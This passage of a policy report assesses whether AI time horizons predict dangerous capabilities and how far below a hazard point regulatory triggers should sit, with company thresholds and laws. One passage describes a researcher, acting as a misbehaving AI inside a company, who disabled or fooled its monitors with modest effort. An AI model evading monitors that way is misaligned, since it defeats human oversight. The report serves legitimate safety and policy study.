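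Removing the trend can also discard information about real progress, since later models are better partly because of better data, algorithms and training, as Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?*. If longer horizons did make models more dangerous, but horizons and danger both grew perfectly steadily, removing the trend would leave no variation to correlate. A correlation of zero therefore means only that the horizon adds no predictive information beyond the release date. That still matters to a regulator deciding which of the models released in the same month to worry about.

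The correlation needed for statistical significance also depends on the number of models. At the usual 5% level, the correlation left after removing the trend has to exceed 0.95 with five models, but only 0.46 with 20.

Even if time horizons predict hazard scores better than release dates do, this may only be because good models tend to be good at everything. An average of ordinary benchmarks would then predict the scores just as well. Zhu tests economic benchmarks by predicting each one from the others, on models left out of the fitting. A similar test for horizons would predict hazard scores from release date, then from a general capability score, and then from that score and the horizon together. If adding the horizon reduces the errors, it provides information that the general score doesn't.

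### One general factor behind most benchmarks

Several studies have looked for a general factor, the weighted average of benchmark scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a dominant one across twelve benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and work by Zhu did the same with newer models and also removed the trend over time.

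| Study | Models with complete results | Share of variation in the first factor | Share after removing the date trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 70.8% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 74.5% | 59.6% |

A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Zhu's percentages are shares of only the variation that benchmarks have in common, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, most of the general factor remains in both studies that removed the trend. Krakauer's average correlation between benchmarks fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. Models that do well for their age on one benchmark usually do well for their age on others, which gives some support for using a single number to measure capability.

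The factor may be getting weaker, though. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it captured 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from the period when reasoning models arrived. Four models are too few to establish a change. If the factor is weakening, a model's horizon will become a worse guide to its other abilities.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a general factor that accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores, and a second, borderline factor. Models that score high on the second factor are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest are all Claude models. Epoch suggests that the general factor might exist because one underlying ability improves everything, or because companies work separately on many abilities that customers want.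 It treats the second factor as weak evidence for separate work. If companies do work on abilities separately, they could lengthen a model's time horizon without making it better at biology, or do the reverse.

### Horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method puts each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

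Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R², the share of variation that the line accounts for, was 0.85. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had a negative R², which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. That is odd for a coding test, but few models had both a SWE-bench Verified score and a METR horizon.

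The fitted line converts a capability score C into a horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

OpenAI's o3 has a score of 2.51, which gives a predicted horizon of 1 hour 48 minutes, fairly close to METR's measurement of 1 hour 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4 has a score of 2.26, which gives a predicted horizon of only 43 minutes, but METR measured 1 hour 20 minutes. The index puts o3 well ahead, while the measured horizons are almost equal. Claude's measured horizon could be longer than predicted because Claude is strong at agentic software work, which the horizon would capture better than a broad average does. The gap is also less than a factor of two, so measurement error could account for it.

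*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an even closer fit (R² above 0.99) with Anthropic's own version of the index. It predicts a horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, for which METR had no published figure in May 2026. The fit uses a few models that one company released in sequence, so the shared trend inflates it. If the relationship were that close for every model, the horizon would contain almost no information that the index lacks.

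Epoch AI's index can also cover models that METR hasn't measured. When Epoch launched the index, it found that a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch also reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points since January 2026. If the conversion still holds, that gap would be 1.6 doublings, or about a threefold difference in horizon.

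### General capability and hazard scores

Ren and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between models' general capability and their scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. However, they did not adjust for the trend over time, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from doing laboratory work. The dip with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that measured help with the full chain of biological steps follows time horizons less closely.

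Success on hacking challenges also correlates strongly with general reasoning, according to the 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers 13 models. But the same models consistently failed challenges that needed long plans, and they rarely recovered after a failed first attempt. A general score could therefore predict performance well on easy hacking tasks but poorly on hard ones.

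Epoch AI's cyber index comes closest to the comparison in the invented example, because it shows how far a model is from the trend. Mythos Preview was an estimated seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If horizons predict hacking skill, these models' horizons should also have been unusually long for their release dates.

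Nobody can check this with METR's published data. METR's May 2026 update had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 and one only for an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch found that version much weaker at hacking than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. The same update included METR's warning about time horizons above 16 hours.

Open-weight models may tend to be weaker at hacking than closed models with the same general capability score. Epoch estimates that open models are four months behind closed ones on general capability, while AISI estimates that two leading open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tests. But the two estimates overlap at four months and cover different sets of models, so the gap in hacking may not really be larger.

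The replication experiment by Air and colleagues allows a direct comparison between time horizons and a hazard score, but for only four models: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The correlation between the logarithm of their horizons and their success at copying a model is 0.89. Removing the release-date trend raises it to about 0.97, but with four models this adjusted correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant.

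These four horizons also lie within about 16% of a steady exponential trend. METR (2026) found that one modelling choice, capping task length at eight hours, lowers 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The distances from the trend are about as large as that effect, so the correlation between those distances could easily be noise.

### Where task length does not predict success

In some kinds of work, longer tasks are not harder for AI. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. More expensive jobs should usually take longer, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. In METR's January note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. Price may be a poor measure of working time, since clients also pay for urgency or rare skills. But the result still casts some doubt on the time-horizon method,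 because SWE-Lancer consists of software work, where the method is supposed to work best.

The largest counterexample comes from ordinary office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. A tenfold increase in task length reduced the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to 53%. If each doubling of length halved the odds of success, as in the examples used so far, the rate would have fallen to 13%. In about half of the job families, length had no statistically significant effect.

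With a curve this flat, a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would fall to 50% only on tasks of about 32 hours, so a gain or loss of a few percentage points can move its horizon across several bands. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, although the success rate itself rises by only 8 to 10 points a year.

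Part of the flatness may come from random errors in the workers' estimates of how long each task takes, which would make length seem less important than it is. The models also produced a single piece of text rather than working through a long series of actions. That makes the study a poor guide to network intrusions but a fairly good comparison for biological advice, where a model also answers in text and a person does the rest.

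### Declared thresholds and measured horizons

A time horizon could also be used to predict whether a company will decide that a model has reached, or may have reached, a dangerous-capability threshold. But companies define these thresholds differently. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model could lead to. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold.

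The table brings together cases from earlier sections and adds Mythos Preview. It is not a complete list of such decisions.

| Model | Date | Hazard | Judgment | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Biological weapons | Anthropic could not rule it out | 1 h 20 min |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | OpenAI treated it as "High" as a precaution | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Biology and chemistry | OpenAI treated it as "High" | 2 h 17 min |
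| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Cyber | No formal threshold, but Anthropic restricted access | No reliable figure |
| Anthropic's models | July 2026 | Automated AI research | METR thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold | No reliable figure |

For biology, the two measured horizons are less than one doubling apart. This may not reflect a consistent danger level, because both decisions came within three months of each other, when all the leading models had similar horizons. Cyber and automated research have no usable horizon to compare, and METR, not the developer, made the research judgment. Autonomous replication has no entry.

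A test of prediction must also include models that did not receive stronger safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 (1 hour 8 minutes) and o3 (1 hour 30 minutes) stayed below the biology threshold. A cut-off at 1 hour 15 minutes would have wrongly flagged o3, and a cut-off at two hours would have missed Opus 4. No cut-off classifies all four of Sonnet 4, Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5 correctly, and the best cut-offs classify three correctly.

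A rule that flagged every model released after April 2025 would also get three right, wrongly flagging only Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day as Opus 4. The general index also does poorly on these models, since it ranks o3 above Opus 4. The comparison covers very few models, and it tests whether a measure can predict two companies' cautious decisions, not danger itself.

### What a horizon adds

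Knowing a model's time horizon as well as its release date very probably improves predictions of its dangerous-capability scores. Zhu predicted scores on economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, and got an R² of 0.46 from release date and model size. A simple average of scores on the other benchmarks gave 0.77. METR's time horizons track general capability closely, so they should have much of the same advantage, especially in distinguishing a small, cheap model from a leading one released the same week. Nobody has run the same comparison on dangerous-capability scores.

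There is no good evidence yet that adding a model's time horizon improves predictions of dangerous capabilities made from a general capability score. It is most likely to help with hacking, replication and automated research, which require a model to carry out long sequences of actions on a computer. A general score combines that skill with results on vision and mathematics. For biological advice, a test of relevant knowledge would probably be more useful than either a time horizon or a general score.

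To settle the question, researchers would need about 20 recent models, each with a measured time horizon, a general capability score that excludes the hazard benchmarks, and results on the same hazard tests. METR's public data cover 26 AIs, but they go back to 2019, and the oldest would score close to zero on any serious hazard test. Until a better dataset exists, a regulator could use either a time horizon or a general score to decide which models to test first, but neither can replace the hazard tests.

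## How far below the danger point a trigger should sit

A duty that starts only when a model reaches the hazard horizon comes too late. The developer may have used the model internally for months before outsiders tested it, and newer models keep improving while safeguards are being built. The trigger, the measured value at which a duty starts, therefore has to be lower than the hazard horizon, and the deliberate gap between them is called the buffer.

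### A formula for the buffer

The buffer has to cover the growth in horizons during the lead time, which runs from the day a developer starts using a model internally to the day adequate safeguards are working. If horizons double every D months and the lead time is L months, they grow by a factor of 2^(L/D). The measured horizon could also be too low, so the formula divides by an error factor, E, as well:

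trigger = hazard horizon ÷ 2^(L/D) ÷ E

Suppose a hazard becomes possible at a time horizon of one work month, or 167 hours. Suppose also that outsiders first test a model two months after internal use begins, safeguards take another six months, and the true horizon could be twice the measured one. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of 4.7 over those eight months. Dividing 167 hours by 4.7 gives 36 hours, and halving that to allow for measurement error gives a trigger of about 18 hours. At seven months per doubling, close to METR's original estimate, horizons grow by a factor of only 2.2, and the trigger is about 38 hours.

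Public models have already passed the lower figure of 18 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, so at the current pace the best model passed 18 hours around September. If that model's true horizon is twice its measured one, models will reach a horizon of one work month in about six months, two months before a regulator who starts now would be ready.

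Writing a fixed number of hours into law would be risky, because when growth speeds up, the trigger has to be lower to give the same warning. A 38-hour trigger gives eight months of warning if time horizons double every seven months, but only about four months at the current pace. A law could instead set the months of warning required and have an agency recalculate the hours.

The agency would still have to guess how long the current pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, put growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR still estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months.

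### Lead time and measurement error in practice

The six-month lead time in the example may be too short to put working safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks that it had not noticed earlier.

Monitoring software can have similar weaknesses. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. But if the lead time ends when a company switches its monitors on, the company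 has no time left to find and fix such flaws.

Outsiders also can't easily tell when the lead time starts. Brinsa calls the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful dates in METR's investigation of the company. A regulator who knows only the public release date has to guess how long the model was in use before then.

An error factor of 2 looks low for recent models. One way to choose the factor is to divide the top of the 95% confidence interval by the central estimate. That gives 2.2 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The factor grew as fewer tasks remained that the models could fail. METR acknowledged this problem even when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026.

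The test also has to be able to measure a horizon as long as the trigger. In late 2025, METR checked the limits of its original suite by estimating the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, and METR considered even this too generous. A regulator using that suite could not have told whether a model had reached an 18-hour trigger.

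The table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

| Assumption changed | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 18 h |
| Horizons double every seven months | 38 h |
| Outsiders test only every six months, adding up to six months of lead time | 5.6 h |
| The true horizon could be 5.5 times the measured one | 6.5 h |
| The hazard becomes possible at 30 hours | 3.2 h |
| The hazard becomes possible at 80 hours | 8.6 h |
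| The hazard becomes possible at 3,000 hours | 321 h |

### When the hazard horizon is wrong

The last three rows matter most, because nobody has measured a hazard horizon for any of the four hazards. For autonomous replication, METR's published reasoning was compatible with a hazard horizon of 30 hours or 3,000 hours. The resulting triggers, 3.2 hours and 321 hours, differ by a factor of 100. The best public models passed the lower trigger in late 2025 and, at the current pace, would reach the higher one around the end of 2027.

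The other terms can't offset an error of that size. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6, adding the six-month testing interval and raising the error factor to 5.5 would together lower the trigger by a factor of only 18.

For automated research, a plausible guess at the hazard horizon would have set the trigger too high. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, when the best public horizons were no longer than about 27 hours. A regulator who had taken 27 hours as the hazard horizon would have set the trigger at 2.9 hours, which Claude Opus 4.5 passed in late 2025, almost a year before METR's finding. A regulator who had assumed a work month would have set it at 18 hours, which public models did not reach until about the time METR's staff were inside Anthropic measuring the acceleration.

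A long hazard horizon may also be misleading because people can divide long projects into shorter ones. Cotra suggests that many software projects that take a person months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the work. A hazard that takes a person a work month would then be possible at an 80-hour horizon, and the trigger would drop from 18 hours to 8.6.

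Cotra doubts this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, partly because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more records than people do. She also assumes consistent success at 80 hours, which is more demanding than a 50% horizon of the same length.

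The formula doesn't work for some hazards. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon marks the point where AI replaces a company's programmers, and an AI that advises a person in a laboratory can be dangerous with a horizon of only minutes.

### Buffers already in use

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains the clearest published buffer. METR worked in the opposite direction from the formula, projecting the measured horizon up to a 20-hour ceiling. It chose its 60-day allowance for unreleased models before OpenAI told it anything on the subject.

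The ceiling was 7.4 times the measured horizon. The six-month forecast and the 60-day allowance add up to eight months, as in the example. If horizons doubled every four months, the faster of the two trends METR considered, they would grow fourfold in that time, leaving a 1.85-fold margin for error.

The margin was smaller than it appears from the central estimates. When METR counted cheating as success and left out the faulty tasks, it estimated the model's current horizon at 5 hours 15 minutes, but the 95% interval extended to 17.4 hours. At the upper end of that interval, the model might already have been above the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR projected as the worst case for April 2026, though still below the ceiling.

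Company policies build in time mainly through regular testing. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review of twelve published safety policies, of which nine set requirements for how often to evaluate models, nine had capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. A testing interval adds to the lead time needed, because a model can cross a threshold the day after a test. Anthropic's second risk report covers February to July 2026, about half a year. At the current pace, time horizons more than triple over that period.

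Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of progress. This also leaves a buffer between the doubling and the dangers that faster research could bring, but nobody has expressed that buffer in hours or months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the threshold since the previous report and has a section on reviewing models before internal use. Such a review could remove the first part of the lead time if it were combined with outside testing.

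### How the forecasts held up

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, nearly matching METR's worst-case projection for April, though it was tested on a newer task suite and the projection was for another company's models. A projection that should be too low only 2.5% of the time for one company could still be a poor guide to the industry.

The result depended heavily on which company's model was used. METR's projection for OpenAI multiplied the measured horizon by about five. The same multiplier applied to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, would have given about 24 hours, above the 20-hour ceiling. A buffer meant to protect the public has to start from the best model anywhere, including models the evaluator has not been asked to test.

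On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon across all developers would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with her 20th percentile at 15 hours and her 80th at 40. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up.

Seven weeks later, Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative. Of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

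At face value, Cotra's January forecast has done better than her March one. At the current pace, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours in November to about 35 hours at the end of December, which is inside her January range. Passing 100 hours by then would take almost two doublings in six weeks. But the November figure comes from new, harder tasks, and her March guess was about tasks like those in the earlier suite. If an hour of human work on the new tasks is harder for an AI, both the 27-hour figure and the guess of over 100 hours could be right. A law with a 24-hour trigger would therefore have to name the task suite, or developers and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether a model had reached it.

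Forecasts of the hazard were less accurate than forecasts of the horizon. Researchers who knew the horizon data had expected little acceleration in 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*, although their group had judged in August that progress was behind it. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.6 in five months, so an error of that length would exceed the entire error factor in the example. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can replace a company's human researchers became at least a year earlier, and horizons grow by a factor of ten in a year.

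### Anthropic's July models

Anthropic's early-warning threshold had its first serious test in summer 2026. In its August report, the company rated the risk from automated research as low. METR agreed in its review of that section, but found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The buffer worked in one respect. If the models crossed the threshold in July, they did so while METR and Anthropic both considered the catastrophic risk low, which is when an early warning should come. But the warning reached the public late and remained uncertain. Anthropic assessed its models as of July 15 and published its report on August 14, and METR published its review on November 5. At the current pace, the longest time horizon doubles in the 113 days between July 15 and the review.

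Anthropic's position had also changed by then. Cotra reports that in early November the company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She reads METR's findings and Anthropic's policy as showing that models had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

The disagreement is partly about measurement error, which the threshold does not allow for. METR's range for the pace ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so the true pace could be about 1.5 times its central estimate of 2. To allow for an error that large and act before the pace had actually doubled, Anthropic would have had to act when its own estimate reached about 1.3. Its private estimate in August was just below 2, so it would already have passed that point. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September,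 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which is also above 1.3.

Better tests might have narrowed the range. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had reached their limits by the February 2026 report, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The blog post on the August report says that Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached their limits too. When tests reach their limits, a company can't calculate an error factor from the scores and has to rely on judgment.

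Outside checks can shorten the delay only if they come early enough. Brinsa argues that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure, if it happens at all. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's records and staff, but it neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

### What an early trigger costs

Halving the trigger makes the duty start one doubling time earlier, which is currently 3.6 months. Allowing for tests every six months lowers the example's trigger from 18 hours to 5.6 hours, so the duty starts six months earlier. Raising the error factor from 2 to 5.5 makes it start about five months earlier. If the original assumptions were right, the developer has the duty for those extra months with no gain in safety.

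The burden of acting six months too soon depends on the duty. Reporting a test result that early is a small burden, but holding back a model for six months could make it worthless, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A developer who had to hold back a model would have good reason to object to a large error factor.

A lower trigger also covers more developers. Epoch AI's index suggests that the best open-weight models have horizons about a third as long as the best closed ones, or roughly 9 hours when the closed ones reach 27. At that point, an 18-hour trigger would apply only to the leading closed models, while a 5.6-hour trigger would also cover open models, whose developers may have fewer people to run tests and write reports. Covering open models is an advantage if they do pose the hazard, because nobody can recall their weights after release.

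False alarms could do more lasting damage. If models keep crossing a trigger and nothing bad happens, regulators may stop taking it seriously, and companies may ask to raise it just as it becomes useful. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's threshold definitions have become more detailed. More detail makes a threshold easier to check, but a company that writes its own thresholds can still move them as its models get close.

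An early trigger puts a company at a competitive disadvantage if its rivals don't adopt one too. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company has weaker or less verifiable triggers, others come under pressure to match it. A common minimum would spread the burden across companies, but any mistake in the hazard horizon would then affect all of them at once.

### Whether inflated benchmarks already provide a margin

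Developers could argue that the error factor should be smaller than 1, because benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. METR used a version of this argument in 2025. The argument looks stronger given the gap Naam found between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI and Google. At a 50% success rate, METR's horizon of 27 hours is about 11 times the one implied by OpenAI's figures.

If the factor of 11 applied to the example, a hazard that takes 167 hours of real work would not become possible until benchmark horizons reached about 1,900 hours, nearly a work year. Eight months of lead time would then put the trigger at about 400 hours, and current models would be far below that.

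This correction works only if the 167 hours refers to real work. A hazard horizon inferred from benchmark scores already includes the overstatement, so correcting for it again would count it twice. For example, the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled while public models had benchmark horizons of 27 hours or less, however short their horizons on real tasks were. The factor of 11 is therefore no reason to raise an automated-research trigger based on that observation.

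The overstatement also varies too much with the kind of work to serve as a general margin. In March, Cotra thought that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a compiler or moving a large game to a new platform. METR's suite gave a horizon of about 12 hours, so by Cotra's estimate it understated what agents could do on such tasks by a factor of eight or more. Breaking into a computer also has a clear goal and quick feedback, so it may be more like writing a compiler than like the research tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate. A regulator who raised a cyber trigger elevenfold because agents struggle with research might therefore be correcting for an error that doesn't exist in hacking.

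## What laws, company policies and proposals use as triggers

At least one company policy ties duties to task length, and an earlier Anthropic policy did too. The American and European laws discussed here use other triggers, mainly computing power and revenue. Most company thresholds describe an ability, such as hacking well-protected systems, or an outcome, such as AI progress doubling in speed.

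### Two company policies that count hours

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) grades a model's autonomy partly by how long its tasks would take a person.

| Microsoft's level | What the model can do | Consequence | Nearest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks of less than an hour | Ordinary release | Under an hour |
| Medium | Tasks worth a few hours of labour, with human help on complex errors | Ordinary release | Hour to workday |
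| High | A range of general tasks worth multiple days of labour, correcting its own errors, or nearly all coding at an expert's level | Further review and mitigations | Above a workday |
| Critical | All of AI research and development, far more cheaply than people | Further review and mitigations | None |

Microsoft encrypts the weights of a model at the High level, restricts access to them and guards them against most cybercrime groups and insiders. It must reduce the risk to medium or low before release, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it can't.

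Microsoft gives no success rate, so it is hard to say when models reach the High level. If "multiple days" means two workdays, or 16 hours, a projection from METR's November figure at the current pace implies that the best public models passed that length at a 50% success rate in late August 2026 and will pass it at 80% in about April 2027. Microsoft also leaves a gap between "a few hours" and "multiple days", so a model that can do one-day tasks has no obvious level.

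Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, the stricter security standard it later applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would also publish an update on its progress and start testing for more dangerous levels of research automation. If a model fell short of the checkpoint, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out those levels.

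The checkpoint covered two of the four hazards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes an October 2024 version that names automated AI research and AIs that earn money to run copies of themselves.

This policy didn't specify a success rate either. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, Claude Opus 4 would complete 40% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour ones. Claude Opus 4.5, released half a year later, would complete 71% and 38%. Either model could count as the first to reach the checkpoint, depending on the required success rate. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, and its current table of thresholds doesn't include task lengths.

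### Computing power, revenue and designation

| Law | Main trigger | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Revenue above $500 million, for developers of frontier models | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
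| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the European Commission | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security |

A first violation of New York's RAISE Act carries a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

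The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ operations, as quoted in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, and its criteria for doing so include the model's level of autonomy. The Commission could therefore consider a time horizon under the existing law, although no particular horizon would oblige it to act.

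Training compute is fairly easy to estimate. A rule of thumb that Osogami cites multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold but below California's.

The same rule suggests that some models with hazardous abilities fall below both figures. Qwen3.6-27B, the small open model from the replication tests, has 27 billion parameters. It would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, four times as many as Llama used. It probably used fewer, though the rule leaves out some later stages of training.

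The American laws mostly let companies decide which abilities are dangerous. Anterola and colleagues report that SB 53 and the RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Computing power and revenue determine who has to write a safety framework, and each company then chooses its own thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for these laws and for the EU's.

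A company's own threshold can acquire some legal force, because SB 53 allows penalties when a large developer fails to follow its published framework. If the law covers Microsoft and Microsoft publishes this framework to comply with it, the framework's threshold of "multiple days" of human labour may already be a legal trigger in California, but only for Microsoft.

### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

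The table paraphrases each company's wording. The OpenAI text dates from April 2025 and the Google DeepMind text from September 2025.

| Company | AI research | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | None |
| OpenAI, High | – | AI removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations against fairly well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful flaws |
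| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | AI helps with major attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

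Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective compute by 9 in a year, a doubled pace multiplies it by 81. The baseline pace must have lasted at least three generations of models. Anthropic clarified the definition in April, after readers pointed out the original wording was unclear.

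When Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to log and analyse all critical AI development, including its own staff's work. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. If it redacts a risk report so heavily that outsiders can't judge the conclusions, it must give a nearly complete version to an independent reviewer, who can publish criticisms.

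Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop training or release. Anthropic recommends that every developer at this level be able to show that even teams backed by leading states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. But it won't commit to meeting that standard alone, because less careful rivals might then set the pace of AI development. If it is clearly ahead of them, however, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. GovAI notes that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, did commit it to pausing if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level.

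Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and deceive people. A model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable if Anthropic gave it more access.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High cyber rating probably also calls for protections against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company.

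In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber threshold. The company had earlier written that it could not rule this out, and it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. METR's figures, projected back to that date, put the best public software horizon at about 16 hours. OpenAI based its judgment on cyber tests and experts, and the definition of Critical includes no task length, but a trigger set at a time horizon of one work week would have missed Astra.

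Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Astra's safety monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August, just before it gave a model the top rating for the first time.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for cyber offence, loss of control and other hazards. OpenAI (2026) presents it as an explanation of how the company follows California's and the EU's rules, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

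The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research comes far too late. The threshold applies only after a fivefold pace of progress has lasted "several months". If that means six months, AI would have made two and a half years of ordinary progress by then. The post also objects that OpenAI never defines a generation of progress, and that outside evaluators checked GPT-5.5 in the other categories but not this one.

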